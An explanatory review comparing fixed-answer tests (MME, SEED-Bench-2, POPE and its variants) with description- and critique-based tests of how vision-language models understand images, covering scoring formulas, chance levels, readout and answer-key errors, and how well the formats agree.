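# Generative critique versus multiple-choice and yes/no tests of how well vision-language models understand images

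## What do yes/no, multiple-choice and critique tests ask of a model?

Vision-language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini models and Alibaba's Qwen-VL series, are AI systems that take images and text as input and produce text. Researchers mostly test them with fixed-answer tests, whose questions have a short correct answer set in advance, either "yes" or "no" or one option out of four. In a smaller body of work, researchers have the model write a generative critique, a text that describes, interprets or assesses an image and has no single correct version. They then compare the critique with what experts wrote about the same image, or score it against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria or a described rating scale. Most public claims about how well models understand images are based on fixed-answer scores, so it matters what those scores can support.

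### One painting, three requests

*VULCA-BENCH* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of artworks paired with expert critiques, uses a Chinese ink painting of plum blossoms as its example. In Chinese painting, the plum blossom stands for resilience in adversity and is one of the "Four Gentlemen", a traditional group of plant subjects. Critics judge such a painting partly by *qiyun shengdong*, or "spirit resonance".

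A yes/no probe about this painting might read, "Are there blossoms on the branch? Please answer yes or no." A correct "yes" establishes very little, because a model that answers "yes" to every question also gets it right. The test is much stronger with a second question whose correct answer is "no", such as "Is there a bird on the branch?" Two correct answers are fair evidence that the model can tell what is in the picture from what is not, at least for blossoms and birds, but no evidence that it understands what the blossoms mean.

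A four-option question can test symbolic meaning, as in "What does the plum blossom stand for here: resilience, wealth, a happy marriage or long life?" A model that picks "resilience" links plum blossom to resilience more strongly than to the other three. But it may not have used the painting, because the question names the plant and the association appears in handbooks of Chinese art. Replacing "the plum blossom" with "the flower" would change what the question measures, because the model would first have to identify the plant.

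The third request is "Write a critique of this painting." This prompt doesn't mention the plum, resilience or the Four Gentlemen, so the model has to name the plant, bring up its symbolism, and connect that symbolism to something visible in the painting. Yu and colleagues sort the content of a critique into five levels, from visible features up to philosophical aesthetics, and note that a model can get the blossoms and ink technique right while missing the higher levels. A good critique is therefore stronger evidence of understanding than a correct choice among four options. A poor critique is harder to interpret, because a model that never mentions resilience may lack the association or may have written about the brushwork instead.

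A critique test differs from a multiple-choice test in requiring the model to produce an answer rather than recognise one. *AlignMMBench* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a set of Chinese-language questions about images, includes an item that moves from recognising to producing within a single conversation. The user first asks whether a painting is in ink or watercolour. After the recorded reply, "watercolour", the user asks what evidence there is for that. Random guessing would get the first question right half the time, but it could not produce an answer to the second.

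### Two meanings of "critique"

"Critique" has two meanings in this literature, which are easy to confuse when searching for papers. VULCA-BENCH uses it for a commentary on an image, while *MM-CRITIC* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a commentary on another model's answer. MM-CRITIC has 4,471 samples from more than 500 tasks. Each sample contains a question and a model's response, and the model under test has to judge whether the response is correct and explain why, improve a weak response, or choose the better of two. For the plum painting, the model might be given the answer "a cherry tree in watercolour" and have to find both mistakes.

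CritiqueVLM, the scoring model that Wu and colleagues trained for AlignMMBench, is another example of critique in this second sense. It takes a question, a reference answer and a model's response as input, but not the image, and outputs a score from 1 to 10. The comparison between critique tests and fixed-answer tests concerns critiques in the first sense, commentaries on images, though skill at marking answers becomes relevant once someone has to score a critique.

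### How MME and SEED-Bench-2 turn answers into scores

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) chose yes/no questions for their *MME* test largely because the answers are easy to measure. Open-ended answers need a person or a GPT model to score them, and the team worried that such scores would be inaccurate and subjective. They also tried multiple-choice questions, but found that models at the time might not be able to follow the longer instructions.

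MME has 14 subtasks. Ten cover what MME calls "perception": judging the existence, number, position and colour of objects, recognising film posters, celebrities, scenes, landmarks and artworks, and reading text. The other four cover what it calls "cognition", which includes commonsense reasoning, arithmetic, translating from Chinese and reading computer code. Each image comes with two questions, one whose answer is "yes" and one whose answer is "no". MME's developers wrote all the questions by hand to reduce the risk that models had already met them in training.

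Each subtask score is the sum of two percentages. Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly, and Accuracy+ is the share of images for which it answers both questions correctly. The maximum is 200 per subtask, which adds up to 2,000 for perception and 800 for cognition.

These totals mean little without the chance level, the score expected from random guessing. Guessing gets 50% accuracy and 25% accuracy+, which makes 75 points per subtask and 1,050 points out of 2,800. A model that always says "yes" also gets 50% accuracy but 0% accuracy+, for a total of 700. PandaGPT, a 2023 system, scored exactly 50% accuracy and 0% accuracy+ on counting, position, colour and text reading. Its accuracy alone would have looked like guessing, but the two scores together fit a model that gives the same answer to both questions. Fu and colleagues describe such models as constantly answering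 "yes".

One weakness of the sum is that it gives every subtask the same weight, although the artwork subtask has 200 images and the arithmetic subtask only 20. One wrong answer in an otherwise correct pair lowers the score by 0.75 points in artwork and 7.5 points in arithmetic. Four arithmetic questions can therefore account for a thirty-point gap between two models.

*SEED-Bench-2* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2023) has 24,371 multiple-choice questions over 27 dimensions. Twenty-two dimensions cover understanding images and videos, from counting objects to recognising emotions and interpreting memes. Two use inputs that mix several images with text, and three require the model to produce images. For part of the test, software extracted captions and object descriptions from each image, and ChatGPT or GPT-4 turned these into a question with four options. The team discarded questions that several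 language models could answer without the image, and human annotators then marked the correct option.

SEED-Bench-2 scores text answers without having the model write any. For each option *c*, the evaluators compute *P*(*c* | image, question), the likelihood that the model would generate the text of that option given the image and the question. They count the option with the highest likelihood as the model's choice, so the order of the options doesn't matter, and neither does a model's failure to reply with a bare "A" or "B". This also makes SEED-Bench-2 a very pure test of recognition. The model can choose "resilience" with a tiny likelihood, as long as "wealth", "a happy marriage" and "long life" are less likely still, even though it might have written something else entirely if it had answered freely.

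In 2023 the best of 23 open-source models averaged 59.2% on the comprehension dimensions and the weakest 30.7%, against a chance level of 25%. If a model either has the answer or guesses evenly among four options, its score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, where *k* is the share of questions to which it has the answer. By this formula, the best model had the answer to about 46% of the questions and the weakest to about 8%. Real models do not guess evenly, so these figures are rough, but they show how much guessing can contribute to a modest score.

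### Errors in both directions

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Few people would doubt that MME's colour questions have something to do with seeing colour. Inferring understanding from a total score is doubtful, and a fixed-answer test can overstate or understate how much a model understands.

A model can answer a yes/no or multiple-choice question correctly without understanding the image, either by guessing or because the question's wording gives the answer away. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) checked 23,250 questions from 18 widely used vision-language tests, excluding MME and SEED-Bench-2. They removed 40.7% of the questions because language models answered them correctly too often from the text alone.

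A yes/no test can also miss understanding that a model has. On MME, GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely used vision model, scored zero on celebrities because it refused to identify people. It came tenth in perception with 1,409 points, but would have come second with the top celebrity score of 179 added. MME also counts a reply as wrong unless it opens with "yes" or "no", so "The branch is covered in blossoms" would be marked wrong on the first question about the plum painting. Fu and colleagues also show a case in which a model answered "yes" even though its explanation correctly stated that the scene was not an office.

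Models sometimes fail a question because the question or its scoring is defective. Yuan and colleagues gave every question to 12 models and found 695 that no model answered correctly. On manual checking, 27.8% of these were defective. The defects they describe include wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions and scoring rules that reject a correct answer in an unexpected form.

Yu and colleagues argue more broadly that MME, SEED-Bench-2 and POPE (a yes/no test of whether models report objects that aren't there) concentrate on perception and leave out cultural understanding. This is a mostly fair description of their coverage, although MME does include commonsense reasoning and SEED-Bench-2 includes memes and emotions. It is weaker as an argument against short answers, because the four-option question about resilience is about symbolism, and Yu and colleagues themselves cite CulturalBench and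 CulturalVQA, which test cultural knowledge in question-and-answer form. If missing subject matter were the only problem, better questions would fix it. The case for critique tests has to rest on what a model brings up, explains and connects when it isn't given a list of possibilities.

Critique tests can also overestimate or underestimate how well a model understands an image. A model may write fluently about plum blossoms and resilience from what it learned in training text, while hardly using the brushwork in the image. It may also leave out things it could have explained if asked.

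### Where the scores stand in 2026

MME and SEED-Bench-2 are now mainly of historical interest as measures of the best models. *InternVL3.5* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, includes MME totals for many systems. The table compares some of these totals with those of the two chance strategies worked out above.

| Respondent | MME total (maximum 2,800) |
|---|---|
| Always answers "yes" | 700 |
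| Tosses a coin | 1,050 |
| GPT-4V | 1,926.6 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2,445.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2,448.0 |
| InternVL3-78B | 2,549.8 |

The highest of these totals is 91% of the maximum. GLM-4.1V-9B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B differ by about two points, although the second is roughly eight times as large. Multiple-choice scores have also risen. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives a score of 89.5% for one of its mid-sized models on MMBench, another general test from 2023. The InternVL3.5 report does not list SEED-Bench-2 among its general tests. It does include SEED-2-Plus, a different test despite the similar name, which it groups with tests on text, charts and documents.

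*PEAR* (2026) and *Test-Time Latent Computation to Improve Visual Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) still use MME, along with POPE, to check whether a new method improves a model. That is a reasonable use for a test that is familiar and easy to run. Ranking the strongest models is harder, because a test no longer separates them well once several approach a perfect score, which is called saturation. Yuan and colleagues found that 49.7% of the questions in their 18 tests had an average accuracy above 90% across the 12 models.

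Saturation alone is not a reason to prefer critiques. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) compares 28 closed-ended and 31 open-ended AI benchmarks and finds no meaningful difference in how saturated they are. Flawed fixed-answer tests also still rank models sensibly. When Yuan and colleagues removed the text-answerable, saturated and defective questions, the average score of 27 models fell by 20.3%, but the ranking hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order). The uncleaned tests are therefore almost as useful as the cleaned one for choosing between two models, but less useful for measuring how much a model understands. The cleaned test also uses fixed answers, so this result doesn't show whether critiques would rank the models in the same order.

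Some evidence suggests that written output carries information that a right-or-wrong mark discards. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) took transcripts of only correctly solved tasks from saturated benchmarks and used language models as judges to compare them in pairs. These comparisons predicted performance on harder, unseen questions with 5.3 times less error than the benchmark scores alone. The method did not always carry over to new kinds of model, and it underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. The transcripts also came from tasks that have right answers, which are quite different from interpreting a painting.

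## What does a yes/no object score measure?

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) consists entirely of yes/no questions about everyday objects. Li, Du and colleagues introduced it in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) to measure object hallucination, in which a model wrongly identifies an object as being in an image. It became the standard test for such errors.

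### How POPE chooses its objects

The most common version uses 500 photographs from MSCOCO, an image collection whose annotators looked for 80 classes of object in every picture. Each photograph has more than three labelled objects and comes with six questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?", each about a different object. According to the labels, three of the six objects are in the photograph and three are not, so the answer is "yes" for 1,500 questions and "no" for the other 1,500.

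The present objects come from the labels. POPE chooses the absent ones in three ways, each producing a set of 3,000 questions. The random set uses any three classes missing from the photograph. The popular set uses the missing classes that are most frequent in the whole collection. The adversarial set uses the missing classes that most often appear with objects in the photograph, so a kitchen without a refrigerator would get a question about a refrigerator.

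POPE's two harder question sets, popular and adversarial, came out of an earlier experiment in which Li, Du and colleagues had four models describe MSCOCO images. Roughly half of the objects that the models invented were among the ten most frequent classes. The models seemed to have learned which objects are common and which tend to appear together. The POPE scores fit this pattern. InstructBLIP, the best of five models, answered 88.7% of the random questions correctly, 81.4% of the popular ones and 74.4% of the adversarial ones.

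### Why POPE does not score captions

The established alternative was CHAIR, which computes the share of objects mentioned in a model's caption that are not in the photograph. Li, Du and colleagues objected that this share depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. For the model LLaVA, it was 10.5% after "Generate a short caption of the image" and 18.8% after "Provide a brief description of the given image", which produced captions about 40% longer. LLaVA and another model, MultiModal-GPT, also swapped places in the ranking. CHAIR also favours models that write little, and InstructBLIP had both the lowest share of invented objects and the shortest captions. Finally, CHAIR needs handwritten rules to match the words of a caption to the 80 classes, and these rules miss some objects and misclassify others.

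These are good reasons. The one about length also applies to critiques, since a longer critique has more chances to be wrong. A yes/no probe avoids this problem because every answer has the same length.

The evidence that POPE is stable is weaker than it looks. The team asked LLaVA the questions in four wordings, and its F1 score (explained below) stayed between 66.7 and 68.7 out of 100. But LLaVA answered "yes" to more than 95% of the questions in the original wording, and a model that always answers "yes" gets 66.7 however the question is worded, so there was little room for the wording to affect the score. The team also compared the answers of two models that said "yes" less often with captions those models wrote, and found few contradictions.

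Li, Du and colleagues wrote that a model with a higher POPE score is not necessarily the stronger model overall.

### Working out an F1 score

POPE's main metric is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that the model confirms). *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (Jayakumar and Thilak, 2026) reports the full counts for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, on the 3,000 adversarial questions. The model correctly said "yes" 1,174 times (true positives), wrongly said "yes" 182 times (false positives), and wrongly said "no" 326 times (false negatives).

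- Precision = 1,174 / (1,174 + 182) = 0.866
- Recall = 1,174 / (1,174 + 326) = 0.783
- F1 = (2 × 1,174) / (2 × 1,174 + 182 + 326) = 0.822

The F1 formula leaves out the 1,318 questions to which the model correctly answered "no". As a result, strategies that ignore the image and get about half the questions right can have very different F1 scores. A model that always says "yes" has 1,500 true positives, 1,500 false positives and no false negatives, so its F1 is 3,000 / 4,500 = 0.667. MultiModal-GPT did this on the popular and adversarial sets. Tossing a coin gives about 0.5, and always saying "no" gives 0. A score of 0.822 is less than half of the way from the always-"yes" score of 0.667 to a perfect 1.

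F1 can also hide what kind of mistakes a model makes. *CAST* (2026), which proposes a method for reducing hallucination, reports 197 false positives and 160 false negatives for the same LLaVA-1.5-7B on the random set, while Jayakumar and Thilak report 43 and 309. In the first result, the model invents slightly more objects than it misses. In the second, it is cautious and misses about seven objects for each one it invents. The F1 scores are nearly the same, at 0.882 and 0.871.

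### How evaluators read the answer

Some of the differences between published scores may come from how evaluators extract a model's yes or no answer, which papers rarely describe. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every step it computes a value, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and in the simplest setting it writes the token with the highest logit. An evaluator can read the written text or compare the logits of "yes" and "no" directly. Comparing logits needs care because the vocabulary of LLaVA-1.5 has four tokens for "yes", with and without a capital letter and with and without a space in front, and four for "no".

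In October 2026 Jayakumar and Thilak audited this step, after their LLaVA-1.5-7B had scored higher than the published baselines they were planning to beat. They tested a readout that compares token 3582 ("yes") with token 1217 ("no"), both in lower case with no leading space. The model never produced either token in 9,000 questions. After the marker that opens its turn, it always produced "Yes" or "No" with a capital letter and a leading space (tokens 3869 and 1939).

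The readout kept all of the model's "yes" answers as "yes", but it also turned 924 of the model's 1,644 "no" answers on the adversarial set into "yes". Of these, 660 had been correct and became false positives, and 264 had been wrong and became true positives. This left 1,438 true positives, 842 false positives and 62 false negatives, so F1 fell from 0.822 to 2,876 / 3,780 = 0.761. The apparent share of "yes" answers rose from 45% to 76%, although the model's actual answers had not changed. F1 also fell on the popular set, from 0.850 to 0.796, and on the random set, from 0.871 to 0.840.

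A readout that takes the highest of the four "yes" logits and the highest of the four "no" logits recovers what LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote. It doesn't carry over to every other model, because vocabularies differ. The audit covered four more models, with these F1 scores on the adversarial set:

| Model | Two LLaVA-1.5 tokens | Eight LLaVA-1.5 tokens | Tokens from the model's own vocabulary | First "yes" or "no" in the text |
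|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.761 | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.822 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 0.667 | 0.000 | 0.852 | 0.852 |
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | 0.707 | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.667 |
| mPLUG-Owl2-LLaMA2-7B | 0.775 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.667 | 0.000 | 0.846 | 0.846 |

An F1 of zero is easy to notice, but the 0.667 for LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2-VL is more misleading because it looks like the score of a weak model that says "yes" to everything. Reading the answer from the decoded text can also give a wrong score. InstructBLIP's decoded text did not begin with the answer, so the search for the first "yes" or "no" found the wrong word and produced the same 0.667.

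The audit does not show that any published result is wrong. Jayakumar and Thilak looked at six papers that report gains for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the adversarial set, and none states which readout it used. Five of the gains are smaller than the 6.1 points that the readout alone can produce. But each gain compares a method with a baseline from the same paper, and if both used the same readout, the comparison is still informative. Jayakumar and Thilak ran LLaVA-1.5-7B with its weights compressed to 4 bits to fit on a small graphics card, so the 6.1-point shift may be larger or smaller at full precision. For the same reason, their score of 0.822 cannot replace another paper's baseline.

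POPE scores do not seem comparable across papers. The six baseline scores for this one model range from 73.5 to 82.1, a wider gap than most of the claimed improvements. Readout, precision, prompt format and decoding could all contribute, and only reruns with these held fixed would separate their effects.

### Errors in the answer key

POPE takes its correct answers from MSCOCO's human annotations. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) checked these answers by relabelling the objects in all 500 images. Two people agreed on a label for each image-object pair: "yes" if the object is visible, "no" if it is not, and "ambiguous" if the answer depends on what counts as that object.

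Of the questions with the official answer "yes", 9.3% had a wrong label and 13.8% were ambiguous. Of those with the answer "no", 1.7% had a wrong label and 4.3% were ambiguous. The wrong "yes" labels mostly involve lookalikes, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle or parsley labelled as broccoli. The wrong "no" labels come from things that are easy to overlook, like a person behind glass. The ambiguous cases include whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

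These rates limit what a POPE score can show. Scored against the original labels, a respondent who agreed with the two labellers on every clear case in the adversarial set would get an F1 of about 0.86 by answering "no" to every ambiguous question, or 0.91 by answering "yes". The best of the 17 open models that Neuhaus and Hein tested scored 0.883, so POPE scores on this set can no longer distinguish a very good model from a perfect one.

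The two researchers built the corrected test, RePOPE, by fixing the wrong labels and dropping the ambiguous questions, then scored the models again. The table shows results for five of the models, with F1 averaged over the three sets.

| Model | POPE F1 (rank) | RePOPE F1 (rank) | "Yes" answers on POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1 (1) | 91.3 (10) | 54.0% |
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9 (3) | 94.2 (1) | 46.0% |
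| InternVL2.5-8B | 89.7 (4) | 91.1 (12) | 52.8% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7 (12) | 94.1 (2) | 43.7% |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 87.4 (14) | 92.9 (4) | 41.2% |

The models that fell say "yes" more often. Under the old labels, a model earned a point for calling the scooter a motorcycle and lost one for correctly saying "no". InternVL2.5-78B averaged 254 false negatives per set on POPE and 78 on RePOPE, so most of the objects it had supposedly missed were either absent from the image or present only under some definitions.

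The change in rank looks larger than the change in score because the top 12 models on POPE were within 1.4 points of one another. RePOPE scores are not directly comparable with POPE scores, because the corrections leave fewer "yes" questions than "no" questions. This lowers the F1 of a model that always answers "yes" from 0.667 to about 0.60. As Neuhaus and Hein point out, better labels do little to reduce saturation, since many of the models are right more than 90% of the time on both kinds of question.

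### Attributes and masked objects

Asking about properties can make the questions harder. In *H-POPE*, Pham and Schott (2024) first ask whether an object is present and, if it is, whether it has a certain colour, material or shape. They choose false attributes in the same three ways that POPE chooses absent objects, and add a fourth that takes an attribute from something else in the picture. For example, if a photograph shows a road sign in front of a green tree, they ask whether the road sign is green. A model that detects both green and a road sign, but not which object is green, will answer "yes".

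When the false attributes were chosen at random, LLaVA answered 80.9% of the object questions correctly but only 66.6% of the attribute questions. InstructBLIP's accuracy fell from 85.8% on objects to 72.2% on attributes, and the third model, mPLUG-Owl, scored close to chance on both. When the false attributes came from elsewhere in the picture, LLaVA and InstructBLIP dropped to about 64–65% on attributes. Pham and Schott call this the hardest setting for all three models, but their figures support that only for InstructBLIP. LLaVA did slightly worse when the false attributes were ones that often occur with the object.

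The bias towards "yes" did not carry over to attribute questions either. mPLUG-Owl answered "yes" to 93% of the object questions in the random set and 45% of the attribute questions. A model's "yes" bias on POPE therefore depends partly on the type of question, and may not be a general tendency to answer "yes".

Some of POPE's original developers have since made a version that changes the image instead of the question. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, Li, Zhou and colleagues covered one object with a black patch in each of 500 images from the MSCOCO training set, which many models learn from. LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered "no" when asked if the covered object was present in only 49% of cases, and most of the 11 models tested stayed below 70%. Size did not help, as the smallest Qwen2-VL model scored 94.2% and the largest 64.2%. One can object that a person who sees a mother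 and daughter looking at a black rectangle on a table might also guess that it covers a laptop.

The team also trained simple classifiers to detect objects from a model's internal activations. On the covered images, these classifiers were right about 95% of the time, compared with 81% for the model's own answers. A wrong "yes" may therefore come from the last step, where the model turns what it has registered into a word, rather than from a failure to register the object's absence.

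### What better questions could fix

Most of the faults described so far can be fixed, some of them easily. Evaluators can take the "yes" and "no" tokens from each model's own vocabulary and publish the individual answers, as Jayakumar and Thilak recommend. They can also use the corrected labels.

They can also stop relying on F1 alone. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), which asks models whether two photographs show the same animal, borrows two measures from signal detection theory. With *H* for the share of true cases in which the model says "yes", *F* for the share of false cases in which it says "yes", and *z* for the inverse of the normal distribution function, they are

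*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

*d′* measures how well the model tells present objects from absent ones, and *c* measures which answer it leans towards, with negative values for "yes". For LLaVA-1.5-7B on the adversarial set, *d′* is about 1.95 and *c* is about 0.2, a slight lean towards "no". Under the faulty readout they become 1.6 and −0.9. That change to a strong lean towards "yes" would have given an evaluator a reason to check the code, whereas an F1 of 0.761 would not.

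More effort could also fix POPE's limited coverage. The THRONE paper, which introduces a test that scores free descriptions, found that POPE samples too few absent objects. An image with five labelled classes lacks the other 75 of MSCOCO's 80 classes, and POPE asks about at most nine of those across its three sets. Asking about all 80 classes in all 500 images would take 40,000 questions, which is feasible. A test can also use classes from outside MSCOCO, since Li, Du and colleagues built versions of POPE with labels from an automatic segmentation tool. *Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision Language Models* has models identify several objects in an image at the same time.

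A yes/no question names the object, such as a refrigerator, so the model only has to confirm or deny that it is there. The question writer has already decided that the refrigerator is worth asking about. Adding more questions does not test whether the model can make that choice itself, because the writer chooses the object in each one.

The format also limits what a test can ask about, because every false statement has to be certainly false. Pham and Schott kept to colour, material and shape because values of these usually exclude one another, and they left out tone and pattern. It would be even harder to write certainly false statements about whether brushwork is lively or a scene is melancholy. Even with the attributes they kept, scoring only "yes" or "no" loses information. In one of their examples, the model is asked whether a fence is made of iron and replies, "No, the fence in the image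 is made of metal." The correct label is "yes", so the answer is marked wrong, just as it would be if the model had mistaken the fence for wood.

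## Do yes/no answers match what the same model writes about an image?

A model can correctly deny that an object is in an image and then include that object in a description. *THRONE* (Kaul, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a photograph of bananas in a shop. The model was asked about one object at a time and answered that there was a banana but no apple or orange. But when asked to describe the image in detail, it wrote that there were apples on the left and oranges in the middle and on the right.

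A model can also leave a nonexistent object out of its description but say it is there when asked. LLaVA-1.5 described a picture of a man on the back of a car without mentioning a traffic light. When asked whether there was one, it wrongly answered "yes" and added that the man was standing near it. Kaul and colleagues call errors in free descriptions Type I hallucinations and wrong answers to direct questions Type II. POPE measures only Type II, and Kaul and colleagues built THRONE to measure Type I.

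### How THRONE and CHAIR score a description

THRONE uses 5,000 MSCOCO photographs and the same 80 object classes as POPE. The model being tested gets the same prompt for every photograph, "Describe this image in detail", which names no object. Three small open language models then read the description without seeing the image. For each class, each answers three differently worded questions about whether the text implies that such an object is present. THRONE uses the result only if all nine answers agree, which discards 2–4% of the results for most models.

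The evaluators compare the remaining results with MSCOCO's labels to get precision and recall, counting each object in the description as a "yes". THRONE averages each over the 80 classes and combines them in a score that gives precision more weight:

*F*₀.₅ = 1.25 × *P* × *R* / (0.25 × *P* + *R*)

LLaVA-1.5 had a precision of 69.9% and a recall of 56.4%, so its *F*₀.₅ was about 67. If the two figures were swapped, its F1 would stay at 62 but its *F*₀.₅ would fall to 59. *F*₀.₅ still gives some weight to recall, which is debatable, because someone who describes a street without listing every handbag has not made a mistake but would score lower on THRONE.

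CHAIR, the word-matching measure from 2018, counts an object as invented if its class appears neither in the photograph's labels nor in any of five human-written captions. It can report the share of mentioned objects that are invented and the share of captions with at least one invented object. Word matching fails when a description uses a word for an object without claiming that the object is in the picture. If a description says that a fruit display looks inviting to shoppers, CHAIR counts an invented person. It also counts the "seat" in "toilet seat" as a chair.

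To compare the two measures, Kaul and colleagues checked 165 descriptions by hand, two thirds of them chosen because THRONE and CHAIR disagreed. After weighting for how often the measures disagree overall, they estimated that 4.3% of THRONE's judgements were wrong, compared with 8.8% of CHAIR's. Many of THRONE's errors came from mismatched class definitions. For example, MSCOCO counts a computer monitor as a TV, but the language models do not.

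### Do the two formats rank models alike?

Across 11 models, the rank correlation between THRONE and POPE was only 0.2. The THRONE paper's abstract describes the two kinds of error as "often anti-correlated", but a weak positive correlation doesn't support that. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7. THRONE itself seems fairly stable, since its rankings on two image collections had a correlation of 0.90 with one outlier excluded.

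LLaVA-1.5 scored higher than its predecessor, LLaVA-1.3, on POPE's yes/no questions (86.1 versus 73.0) but lower on THRONE, which evaluates the descriptions a model writes (66.8 versus 76.5). However, LLaVA-1.3's precision and recall on POPE imply that it said "yes" for 98% of the objects that were present and about 71% of those that were absent. Its low POPE score therefore largely reflects a tendency to answer "yes", which does much less harm when the model describes an image without being asked about specific objects.

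Kaul and colleagues also retrained LLaVA-1.5 to list present and absent objects before doing anything else. With training data from two image collections, its THRONE score rose from 66.8 to 84.1, but its POPE score rose only from 86.1 to 86.7. The POPE score therefore barely reflected a large improvement in the model's descriptions.

The team then asked POPE's question about all 80 classes in all 5,000 photographs, a version called POPE-C. This raised the correlation with THRONE only to 0.4. LLaVA-1.5's F1 score fell from 86.1 to 69.7. LLaVA-1.3's fell from 73.0 to 14.3, because only about one in thirteen of its "yes" answers was right. Kaul and colleagues conclude that POPE severely underestimates this kind of hallucination.

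That is true of the number of errors but not of the error rate. Most of the 80 classes are missing from any one photograph, so a model that wrongly says "yes" to even a small share of them can give more false "yes" answers than correct ones. The published precision and recall imply that LLaVA-1.5 wrongly confirmed about 20% of the absent objects on POPE and at most about 5% on POPE-C. POPE chooses absent objects that are likely to fool a model, whereas most of the 80 classes are easy to rule out.

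A second test from the same period found much better agreement. In *AMBER*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) had nine models describe each of 1,004 images and answer yes/no questions about objects, attributes and whether two objects touch. AMBER scores the descriptions with CHAIR, using its own more detailed labels, and calculates F1 for "no" answers rather than "yes" answers.

| Model | Described objects that are invented (CHAIR) | Descriptions with an invented object | Absent objects denied when asked | Yes/no F1, all questions |
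|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 4.6% | 30.7% | 89.6% | 87.4 |
| Qwen-VL | 5.5% | 23.6% | 83.5% | 84.9 |
| CogVLM | 5.6% | 23.6% | 73.3% | 72.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.8% | 36.4% | 71.5% | 74.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 8.8% | 38.2% | 80.2% | 81.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 10.6% | 39.9% | 80.4% | 78.5 |
| LLaVA | 11.5% | 48.8% | 4.4% | 32.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 13.6% | 65.3% | 66.7% | 64.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 21.6% | 76.1% | 9.4% | 18.9 |

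The rank correlation between the CHAIR and F1 columns is 0.83, or 0.80 counting only the yes/no questions about objects. Most of this agreement comes from the top and bottom of the table. CogVLM, LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2 take third to sixth place on both measures, but in nearly opposite order. THRONE may have found so little agreement because its models were all of similar size and none was as strong as GPT-4V. A yes/no score can probably be used to distinguish a model that describes images very well from one that describes them very badly, but I would not trust it to rank models of similar quality.

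The original LLaVA shows the most striking mismatch. When asked about objects that weren't in an image, it correctly answered "no" only 4.4% of the time, yet about 88% of the objects it mentioned in its own descriptions were present.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has looked at single objects instead of rankings. In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA-1.5-7B caption 500 MSCOCO images. They then asked the same model whether each object it had invented was in the image, and deleted the object from the caption if the model answered "no". The share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 14.3% to 9.3%, and the share of captions with at least one invented object fell from 49% to 36%.

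These figures imply that, when asked directly, the model denied about 39% of the objects it had invented and confirmed the other 61%. The experiment asked only about objects that were not there, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored perfectly.

In *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, Han, Hao and colleagues (2025) turned statements from LLaVA-1.5's descriptions into 100 yes/no questions and judged the model's answers by hand. For objects, 94% of the "no" answers and 97% of the "yes" answers were correct, compared with 77% and 74% for relations and 80% and 82% for attributes. Yes/no answers therefore seem to be a good check for invented objects, but a weaker one for errors in attributes and relations. Results for a later model, LLaVA-NeXT, were similar.

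Yes/no errors and hallucinations in descriptions can also rise or fall together. When Han and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 to prefer descriptions that agreed with its own short answers, its yes/no F1 on AMBER rose from 74.7 to 85.2, and the share of its descriptions with a hallucination fell from 36.4% to 10.3%. Chen and colleagues found that both measures got worse when they trained LLaVA-1.5 on detailed descriptions written by a stronger model, Qwen3-VL-8B. They think LLaVA learned to mention details it couldn't detect in the image.

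The mismatch persists in recent tests, but those tests use LLaVA models that are far behind the best systems of 2026. How often current frontier models contradict themselves in this way is an open question. Researchers have not settled on one measure. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, they usually report CHAIR and POPE side by side.

### Why a description and an answer can differ

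Asking directly about one object can help a model answer correctly by giving it something specific to check. LLaVA-1.5, for example, described a clock on a wall but then correctly answered no when asked whether there was a clock. A direct question can also lead to errors, because it suggests that the object might be there, and a model that tends to answer yes will accept the suggestion.

When a model describes an image, it chooses what to mention, and each word depends partly on the words before it. Once it has written "living room", a potted plant or a dining table is a likely continuation whether or not the picture shows one. Chen and colleagues and Han and colleagues both explain the mismatch this way. This is plausible, but their experiments show only that the answers differ and don't establish the cause.

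Longer descriptions are also more likely to include an invented object. If each object a model mentions has an independent 5% chance of being invented, a description with five objects has a 23% chance of containing at least one invention, and a description with fifteen has a 54% chance. For example, GPT-4V had the lowest share of invented objects on AMBER, but its descriptions were more likely than Qwen-VL's to contain at least one. Its descriptions also covered 67% of the labelled objects, compared with 49% for Qwen-VL's.

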